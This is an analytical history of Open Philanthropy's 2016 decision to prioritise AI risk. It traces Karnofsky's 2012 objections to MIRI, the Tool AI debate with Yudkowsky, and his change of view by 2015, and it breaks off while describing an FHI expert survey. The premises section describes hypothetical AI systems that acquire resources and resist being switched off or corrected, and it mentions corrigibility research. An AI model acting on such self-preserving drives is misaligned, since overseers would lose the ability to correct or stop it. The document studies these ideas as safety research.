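# Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for prioritizing AI risk and its debt to MIRI and FHI

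## What the funder decided in 2016 and what MIRI and FHI had already argued

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco, announced in May 2016 that it would make potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence one of its main priorities. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote the announcement. Four years earlier he had published a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had warned about such risks for about a decade. Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had issued similar warnings, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought them to a wide audience in 2014.

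Open Philanthropy has since funded many researchers who take AI risk seriously. Their agreement with the funder's original case would be weak evidence for it if they and the funder had all taken the argument from the same few people. To find out how far that happened, we need to know what the funder decided and what MIRI and FHI had said before it.

### A funder that expected many failures

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities backed by good evidence. In September 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, a side project for causes that could not meet GiveWell's usual standard of proven, cost-effective and scalable work. GiveWell ran the project with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the EA Forum, an online forum on charitable giving, the partners adopted the name Open Philanthropy Project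 in August 2014. The project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025. For most of its history its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name*.

Few people made the decisions. In 2016 Tuna and Karnofsky approved the grants that staff proposed, according to Karnofsky in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that the organization had deliberately given individual leaders and program officers a great deal of weight, so he thought it useful to tell the public how his own thinking had changed. His reasoning about AI was therefore close to the organization's, although he called his views only "fairly representative" of those of colleagues who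 worked on the subject.

Open Philanthropy's staff compared causes by importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others) and tractability (whether there is useful work to do on it). The funder also had an attitude to risk that it called hits-based giving, which it explained in April 2016 with an example. One grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 deaths. Another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both grants have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and the funder had no preference between them. It was ready to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success was large enough. One of its models was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in harvests.

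Under this policy, staff did not require strong evidence before making a grant. They did not defer to expert opinion either, although they would have taken it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with them. They also accepted some risk of an echo chamber, because the friends who shared their values were often the advisers they found most useful. Such rules can make it hard for outsiders to tell a good early bet from a shared mistake. Open Philanthropy said it expected outsiders to find it overconfident at times, and conceded that they might be right.

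### The announcement of May 2016

Karnofsky mostly committed staff time. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would devote more senior staff hours to AI in 2016 than to its other focus areas. Those hours were scarcer than money, and he was not sure he would find large grants to make. He promised a formal review after about a year.

The announcement turns on a term that Karnofsky defined in a companion post. Transformative AI, wrote Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI technology could pass in any of three ways:

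- it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that leads to such a transition;
- it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people;
- it could drive such a transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system might qualify as transformative AI without being better than people at everything, so the term covers more than the superhuman minds in Bostrom's book. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

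Karnofsky expected progress in AI to do good on the whole, but he worried about two dangers. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use advanced AI to do great harm, for example to build a lasting tyranny. Accident risk is the risk of a catastrophe that nobody intended, for instance because a capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. Much of the accident risk comes from the value alignment problem, which is the difficulty of giving a powerful AI system goals that match what people want. Karnofsky gave less emphasis to a third concern, the loss of jobs to automation, because it would probably arrive gradually and was less likely to become a global catastrophe.

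AI did well on the three criteria, though unevenly. Its importance was exceptional if even part of the reasoning held. It looked neglected because only a few organizations worked on the risks, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size after the entrepreneur Elon Musk turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, and he still thought work on such a distant technology might be futile. It seemed to him that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. He called much of his reasoning highly debatable.

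### MIRI and FHI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Over the next three years, by MIRI's account, Yudkowsky came to see that aligning such machines with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. Its staff wrote for the public and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI led to the community blog LessWrong. In January 2013, after selling the summit to Singularity University, a separate organization, the institute renamed itself MIRI so that people would not confuse the two.

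With the new name, MIRI moved from advocacy to mathematical research on the foundations of reasoning in machines. MIRI (2013) lists Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, among the four participants in its first research workshop, in November 2012. Christiano later became one of four machine learning researchers who advised Open Philanthropy closely, along with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, went on to work for Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares succeeded him at MIRI. The institute was small, with expenses of $1.65 million in 2015, and stood outside academia. Today it calls for a halt to AI development until the alignment problem is solved.

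FHI was part of a university and had a broader research program than MIRI. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it at Oxford in 2005 with part of a large gift from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. At first its few researchers mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central by accident, according to Anders Sandberg's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, and around that time the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of AI safety. FHI grew to about 40 staff before a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring in 2020.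 It closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg was one of the institute's first researchers and says plainly that his history is not unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough, an outsider, tells much the same story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy.

FHI and MIRI had several ties, so their agreement about AI should not count as two independent findings. Yudkowsky took part in an early FHI workshop and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. LessWrong grew partly out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI had helped to start in 2006. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together on the ethics of AI. In 2015 Armstrong and MIRI's Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wrote a paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

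Some of the same people later worked for Open Philanthropy. Dewey, who had worked at FHI and held a research associate's post at MIRI, ran its AI program in 2016. Nick Beckstead, also from FHI, investigated its grant to MIRI and shared a house with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's money cannot have prompted the argument, because its two major grants to FHI, of £1.6 million and £13.3 million, came in 2017 and 2018, well after *Superintelligence* had appeared.

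### The argument in six premises

The case made by MIRI and FHI has six premises. Neither institute published them as a numbered proof, but readers can assemble them from Bostrom's papers, his book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky's papers, above all his chapter on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited.

1. *Machines may come to far exceed human ability.* Bostrom called a mind of this sort a superintelligence, one that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters. Nothing known about brains suggests that they mark the upper limit of intelligence, and hardware can be faster and larger than a skull allows.

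2. *The change may be fast.* A system that can do AI research can improve its own design, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky made it central to his warnings. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction: optimization power, the skilled effort going into the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose the system itself supplies most of the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, while recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R* for some constant *c*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, *R* rises and growth can slow to a crawl. Nobody knew how *R* would behave, so the premise says "may".

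3. *Almost any goal can go with high intelligence.* Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, then more of it makes a system better at reaching its goal without making the goal any better. The thesis is about what is possible. It leaves open which goals engineers will in fact produce.

4. *Most goals give reasons to gain resources and to resist interference.* A system that wants only to win chess games can win more of them with more computers, and it wins none after somebody switches it off. The same holds for a great many other goals, and Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

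5. *A badly specified goal could therefore be catastrophic.* Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no hatred of people, but it has a use for the materials they live on and a reason to stop them from interfering.

6. *The size of the future makes prevention outstandingly valuable.* With advanced technology an enormous number of people could live happy lives across the reachable universe. One might conclude that humanity should hurry. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, drew the contrary lesson for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce: they should maximize the chance that this future happens at all, and put all their efforts into that. The comparison is easy to reproduce. In a future of one billion years, a delay of ten million years costs about 1% of the whole, so it is worth accepting in return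 for one more percentage point of survival. Utilitarians who count only the interests of particular people, rather than the value of creating new ones, should in Bostrom's view accept a modified version of the conclusion.

Most of the reasoning about accidents is in premises 3 and 4. Sandberg sums them up modestly, saying that high intelligence does not guarantee moral behavior and that dangerous behavior is a common outcome unless designers prevent it. Reaching premise 5 also requires assuming that designers will fail to specify what they want and that the finished system will act in the world in pursuit of goals. Karnofsky questioned the assumption about goal-seeking systems in 2012. Eric Drexler of FHI also questioned it in a 2019 report, arguing that a collection of AI services could do most of what people want from superintelligence with little need for a system that has goals of its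 own. Premise 2 matters because people can correct a flawed goal after it does limited damage if AI improves slowly, but may be unable to recover from the first serious failure if it improves quickly.

Premise 6 concerns how much a catastrophe would matter, not whether one will happen, and it can make a fairly small probability decisive. For that reason, some of MIRI's supporters told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He later acknowledged that MIRI's staff rejected that argument, and he found that key people at both institutes generally expected to show that the main scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

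Only part of this was original to the two institutes, as some of the ideas came from others, including Good and Omohundro. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it noted that others had discussed AI risk earlier, but it credited MIRI with an important role in sharpening and publicizing the value alignment problem. MIRI had been writing about that problem since 2001, when very few others were. According to Sandberg, FHI formalized many discussions already under way among people concerned with AI safety.

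### Content, judgment and attention

Saying that Karnofsky "got the argument from MIRI" could mean that he adopted its content, that he trusted the judgment of the people who made it, or only that they drew his attention to the subject. His personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), contains evidence of all three.

Taking over the content of someone's argument means adopting its premises and the steps between them. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. By early 2015 he had accepted that the value alignment problem was a real risk. Adopting an argument doesn't weaken it, and the person who adopts it can still test every step. But that person hasn't discovered it independently, and may share any mistakes in it with the person it came from.

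Karnofsky trusted other people's judgment, which meant leaving at least some of the testing to them. By 2016 he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the issues than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He had also become more willing to give weight to arguments that were popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and that included many people at MIRI and FHI. His trust had limits, since he could evidently accept MIRI's statement of the problem while doubting its attempts at a solution. The funder gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite our strong reservations" about its research, partly in recognition of its early work on the alignment problem.

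The easiest debt to document is how AI risk came to the funder's attention. In 2007 Karnofsky met people who introduced him to Yudkowsky's views, and acquaintances such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman pointed him to "Astronomical Waste". Open Philanthropy says that its informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk. Someone introduced to a subject this way may still gather fresh evidence, in which case their later agreement counts for a good deal. But the introduction still has some influence, because Karnofsky encountered the question as its advocates had framed it, and he was less likely to hear about dangers that had no advocates.

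The difference matters for evidence. Suppose premise 4 contains an error. A funder who took over the content and checked it carefully might find the error, while one who trusted Bostrom would repeat it. A funder who had only heard of the subject from Bostrom might build a case that never used premise 4, and the error would not affect that case. Open Philanthropy's policy of hits-based giving favored checking. It wanted key staff to understand the most important issues themselves, as far as practical, rather than rely on friends and advisers. But the policy also allowed deference, since staff who could not do the work could form "a high-trust relationship" with a better-informed person.

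### From first contact to public explanation

The order of events bears on what could have influenced what.

- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell, and Karnofsky first hears of MIRI's views.
- 2011: He begins to put more effort into thinking about MIRI, mostly in his own time.
- 2012: He publishes his reasons for doubting MIRI's case.
- 2013: He moves to San Francisco and meets more people who work in machine learning.
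- January 2014: His team begins a brief investigation of AI risk. *Superintelligence* appears later that year.
- Early 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, holds a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and the funder sends representatives.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy publishes a report that its staff later described, in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, as their "first brief look" at the area. It helps to pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants and then hires Dewey on contract to survey the field.
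- May 2016: Karnofsky defines transformative AI and announces the new priority.
- September 6, 2016: He publishes the summary of how he changed his mind, with a link to the full account.

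## Why Karnofsky rejected the argument in 2012 and accepted it by 2015

Karnofsky took AI risk seriously well before he agreed to spend money on it. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and enormous benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good place to donate. In 2012 he gave his reasons at length, and by early 2015 he had dropped the one that mattered most to him. Because he wrote down his reasoning before and after he changed his mind, we can see fairly well which parts of MIRI's argument persuaded him and which he merely stopped doubting.

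### A worthy subject and a doubtful charity

Readers of the 2010 post pressed Karnofsky on the size of the stakes. He answered that most arguments for charities working on existential risk depended too little on facts and would sound just as good whatever the state of the world, the proposal or the staff. He also worried about falling for what MIRI itself had named a Pascal's Mugging, in which a payoff is so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify giving money. He would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he objected to stories whose probability he could not estimate beyond saying that it seemed very low.

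In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the matter by phone and then by email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is worse than trying something premature. Karnofsky thought the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who joined the call, thought the most likely outcome was that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what actually happened.

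During the exchange Karnofsky told Tallinn that changing his mind would take either persuasion "at the object level", meaning on the merits of the argument, or a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

### The objections of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) first restated the institute's argument using a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The institute argued that a vastly superhuman machine could be built within 20 to 100 years and would maximize its score whatever people did. It therefore hoped to develop a theory for choosing a score that matches what people want, and called a machine with such a score Friendly. Karnofsky thought this argument skipped important steps.

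Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had succeeded: it had a formal argument that its machine was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. If somebody then switched the machine on, he put the probability of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might state their values correctly and find that those values led to catastrophe. Or the machine might have safe goals but a flawed picture of the world, and nobody would notice the flaw until the machine had already changed its surroundings. He believed that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way.

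With this objection, Karnofsky was rejecting the institute's remedy. He was, if anything, more pessimistic than the institute about the danger of a powerful agent with slightly wrong goals.

Karnofsky's own suggestion was to avoid building agents. He called software like Google Maps a tool, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data. A tool then summarizes the result for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can choose to build a tool. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for example, could display its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

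Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, Karnofsky thought people should expect the same of advanced AI. He thought a very capable tool could help its users work out how to build a safe agent, and would probably make the institute's earlier theory obsolete. The institute had written about "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions, but it pictured the oracle as a confined agent, whereas Karnofsky's tool had no goals to contain. He complained that the institute's supporters assumed agency without arguing for it, and that Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI goals included agency in its definition of AI. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security against such people.

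Karnofsky also found the institute's scenario too specific. He thought its work would matter only if superhuman general AI arrived suddenly, before more limited AI had transformed the world. He expected specialized programs to come first and give people far better tools for studying the problem. He also thought safety might come along with ability, because programmers tend to call a system intelligent when it does what they find helpful. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking irrelevant or meaningless at more than 90%.

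Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make a catastrophe more likely. But he gave little weight to doubts about whether advanced AI would come soon, whether it would be as powerful as the institute supposed, and whether it would attack people when it could negotiate. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in.

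### The missing endorsements

The rest of the post concerned the institute as an organization. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements that justified this. He also complained that it lacked impressive endorsements, which he thought an organization with such important claims should have won if it argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views. He had heard both men speak and suspected that they disagreed with those views.

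Four years later, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that this complaint had mattered more to him than its place in the post suggested. For years he had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he treated the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about them. He reasoned that an important topic usually has a community of experts, and that if those experts did not endorse the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to state.

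Karnofsky then tried to guess the counterarguments. The tool idea was a good candidate because none of the institute's supporters could explain to his satisfaction why AI would take the form of agents, and friends in technical fields often found the idea natural. His objection was thus partly his own reasoning and partly a guess at what absent experts would say. If those experts turned out not to share it, it would lose some of its support even if nobody refuted it.

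### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft of the post and largely accepted it. He said the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorized responses. Muehlhauser used 13,940, in three texts: his own *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a long comment on how the institute had improved its management, and an essay by Yudkowsky.

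Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool AI sounds safe mainly because people describe it in plain English. Nobody can write a program that checks every possible action, so the plan it displays will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. The program must also explain the plan, so its designers need a standard for a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die of it, and he despairs and kills himself. The prediction was accurate, and it got rid of the disease for free. Designers who reward accurate predictions risk answers like this one, but if they reward good outcomes instead, they may get answers that are useful but false.

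Users also could not always protect themselves by checking a program's predictions. If a program displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Karnofsky had imagined that engineers might copy the human method of prediction and run it on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. Unaided human planning could not have done this, so a machine that outdoes humanity at such problems would have to invent and write new programs.

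Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in ignoring tools. The AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not seen them as the obvious answer either. Most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky questioned the 90% chance of disaster, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred able people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so, and that the world would need specialists to judge whichever design turned out to be safest.

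Yudkowsky's list of pioneers weakened Karnofsky's case more than either man noted at the time. Karnofsky suspected that experts ignored the institute because they expected AI to be a tool. If the field's leading figures had never proposed tools as the answer, that was unlikely to be the experts' reason.

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a test case based on AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program could calculate and print AIXI's best policy. People would question the program about the consequences, adjust the goal, and repeat until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that this was not yet possible even on paper. AIXI's goals apply to the data from its sensors, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about the world outside. People also would not understand its model of the world, because it might represent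 things in terms unlike any of ours. Much of the dispute over tools therefore depended on whether people could understand a machine's reasoning.

Tallinn had made the simpler point in 2011 that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a small "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried out the answers. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably easy but doubted that sensible people would do it. He was right that the same system can either advise or act, but companies have since built agents from language models in much the way Tallinn described.

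Muehlhauser answered the charge that the scenario was too specific by writing that the institute did not mean to bet on one design. It wanted to develop experts who could tell which research was likely to stay relevant. Karnofsky thought such a broad mission called for an even more impressive organization. Muehlhauser mostly conceded the point about endorsements, adding that the institute had not tried very hard to get any. The replies therefore weakened the case for tools but not Karnofsky's main reason for doubt.

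### What Karnofsky saw between 2013 and 2015

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky heard more about the AI and machine learning communities from friends who worked in them. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In 2014, his team briefly investigated the subject and talked to a few AI researchers. In a public update that June, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger wrote that the team wanted to know whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act when action might well help. Karnofsky, who later quoted the passage as his own, guessed that it was a failure to act.

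The reception of *Superintelligence* that year changed his mind the most. He thought Bostrom's message was very similar to MIRI's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book. Instead it received a great deal of praise, including from public figures. Such praise is poor evidence about computer science, but Karnofsky also noticed how AI researchers responded. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley who also spoke with GiveWell in 2014, publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky saw no criticism that he found compelling, and no researcher who used his own argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

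Russell's agreement was the sort of endorsement Karnofsky had found missing in 2012. But Russell was already familiar with the subject by then. Yudkowsky had pointed out in his 2012 reply that the standard AI textbook, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI.

Karnofsky's team paused its investigation to wait for the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015. In Open Philanthropy's update on global catastrophic risks that year, he gave the reports from the conference as a second major reason for changing his mind. Many researchers signed an open letter after the conference, but it was too broad for Karnofsky to read as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He learned more from the absence of the strong objections he had expected. However, a conference on AI safety isn't an ideal place to look for such objections,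 since researchers who thought the subject silly had less reason to attend.

Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because he stopped believing that AI researchers had a consensus against MIRI. This does not quite fit either of the conditions he had given Tallinn, because there was still no consensus among researchers in MIRI's favor and most of the change did not come from a better argument.

### The inference from silence, with numbers

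Karnofsky put no probabilities on these judgments, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose that in 2012 he thought there was an 80% chance that experts had strong hidden counterarguments and a 20% chance that they had never seriously engaged with the question. Then a well-known book appears, and the published criticisms are weak. If experts had strong counterarguments, some experts would probably have used them, so suppose the chance of seeing only weak criticism is 10%. If they had not engaged, weak criticism would be expected, so suppose the chance is 60%.

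Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that explanation gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for hidden counterarguments and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for lack of engagement. The probability of hidden counterarguments therefore falls from 80% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. The evidence is six times more probable if experts had not engaged than if they had strong counterarguments, a likelihood ratio of 6.

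But this is a conclusion about experts, and Karnofsky also needed one about AI. Suppose someone who reads MIRI's argument without knowing what experts think gives it a 30% chance of being right, but only 5% if experts have a strong counterargument. Before the book came out, the chance that experts had one was 80%, so the overall estimate was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. Afterwards that chance was 40%, and the estimate doubled to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%. Karnofsky would have been right to take the argument more seriously. Yet even if he had ruled out hidden counterarguments altogether, the estimate would have risen only to the original 30%, because the weak criticism removed a reason to reject MIRI's argument without adding any new support for its content.

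One could reply that surviving open criticism is some support for an argument, since people look for flaws in a prominent book and a bad argument is more likely to have them. The amount of support depends on how hard the critics looked. If a sound argument always survives and careful critics would expose an unsound one 70% of the time, survival raises the 30% estimate to about 59%. With hurried critics who would expose an unsound one only 10% of the time, the estimate rises to about 32%.

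Karnofsky could not easily claim the larger figure, because he attributed the weak criticism to researchers not having thought much about the subject, and such people are not careful critics of it. The more fully this explains the lack of good objections, the less that lack supports the argument.

A researcher might also have an excellent objection but no time or wish to write it up. Karnofsky's original theory was that experts had counterarguments but did not bother to engage, and weak published criticism is not so surprising if that theory is true. If the probability of such weak criticism under the theory is 0.3 rather than 0.1, the chance of hidden counterarguments falls only from 80% to 67%. It drops below half only if that probability is under 0.15, and at 0.6 it does not change at all. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that accomplished people, such as machine learning researchers, are often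 too busy to think carefully about such topics. He took this as a reason to discount their lack of interest, but it also makes their failure to publish good objections less informative.

Karnofsky had better evidence than the published reviews. He had heard, secondhand, that Bostrom's points were new to many researchers. If so, those researchers could not have had answers ready for years, which counts directly against the 2012 theory. But a researcher who meets an argument for the first time may still quickly find a good objection to it.

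The calculation also assumes that the criticisms were weak, as Karnofsky and his colleagues judged them to be. In its 2015 report on AI risk, the organization treated a discussion of *Superintelligence* at Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, as broadly representative of the case against. A reader who found those objections strong would become more confident, from the same figures, that the experts had been right to stay away.

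### Machine learning and a change of trust

Some of the new evidence bore on the argument itself. Karnofsky learned more about deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A system trained to act for reward is already something like an agent, and he now thought that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results, and his tool had depended on people being able to see this. He was aware of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

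MIRI and FHI contributed least to this part of the change, since machine learning researchers developed the methods for their own purposes. This part also concerns the assumption about agents, which Karnofsky had criticized more thoroughly than any other. Still, he ranked it below his new view of the experts' silence, and he continued to think that tools had some potential.

Karnofsky's growing trust in the effective altruism community is harder to count as evidence for the argument, because doing so would partly count the same evidence twice. He wrote that as he came to think better of the community, he became more inclined to believe its members had reasoned carefully about AI. But one of the biggest reasons he thought better of the community was that it now seemed to have been right about AI.

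Karnofsky had other reasons to think well of the community. Open Philanthropy had investigated two more of its favorite causes, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, and rated both highly. Several of the community's organizations, including MIRI, had lasted longer and run better than he expected. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, who seemed to read the research literature as critically as GiveWell did. Karnofsky had also discussed existential risk directly with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), and such conversations helped convince him that MIRI's staff did not rely on Pascal's Mugging. These are reasons to think the community's members were careful, but they are weaker evidence that the members were right about AI.

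Karnofsky had also changed his standard of proof. In 2012 he distrusted simple arguments for surprising conclusions if nobody had tested them in practice, even when they were hard to refute. Reading history softened this view. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, had reasoned from simple premises to conclusions that his contemporaries found repugnant, such as equal rights for women, and many of those conclusions now look farsighted. By September 2016 Karnofsky thought that a "simple, logical argument with no clear flaws" generally deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw. He still wanted to investigate such arguments thoroughly before acting on them. This change could make him more receptive to MIRI's case than he had been in 2012, even if the case itself had not become stronger.

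### A subject without a field

Karnofsky's final explanation for the silence was that he had been waiting for experts who did not exist. He saw no academic field or other mainstream community as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The subject combined technical and social questions, had no clear connection to any near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He thought nobody clearly qualified as an expert, including Bostrom and MIRI's staff, though he knew of no one who had clearly thought about the subject more than they had.

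If he was right, MIRI's lack of endorsements was never strong evidence against it. But if the subject has no experts, nobody is well placed to confirm the argument either. Time spent thinking about AI risk is a poor substitute for expertise. People who find the argument unconvincing usually move on to other work, so those who have thought about it longest will mostly be people who were persuaded early. Karnofsky had good reason to consult Bostrom and MIRI, but they could not give him an independent check on their own conclusions.

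In early 2015 Karnofsky was still not sure that Open Philanthropy should make AI risk a priority, because the events that had persuaded him of its importance might have persuaded other donors too. Elon Musk had given money for AI safety research, so the cause might no longer be neglected. Over the rest of that year Karnofsky looked into where more money could help and changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

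## The estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years

In the May 2016 post that defined transformative AI, Karnofsky wrote that he saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of it within 20 years, or by 2036. He put the probability at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later summarized the post as arguing for a chance above 10% by 2036, which leaves out the more cautious 1% figure.

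Both numbers are minimums, so someone who thought transformative AI more likely than not by 2036 could accept them, and so could someone whose best guess was 2080 but who gave it a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2036.

Karnofsky said that without this view AI would probably still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but a lower priority. The expected value of preparing for transformative AI to arrive by 2036 is proportional to the chance that it does, so the same work is worth a tenth as much at 1% as at 10%. A funder that accepts a low chance of success might still pay for the work at 1%, but other causes would compete much better.

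The estimate also addressed Karnofsky's old worry about Pascal's Mugging. He still rejected the argument that a probability must be reasonably high because nobody can prove it is very low. But he thought he could tell 10% from 5%, and he gave examples of claims he put at 5% or less, including that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years and that a drug extremely effective against a broad range of cancers would reach the market in that time.

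### The survey from FHI

Karnofsky discussed expert surveys first because he thought readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence. He relied on an FHI survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" existed. They defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely such machines were to turn out extremely badly, meaning an existential catastrophe.

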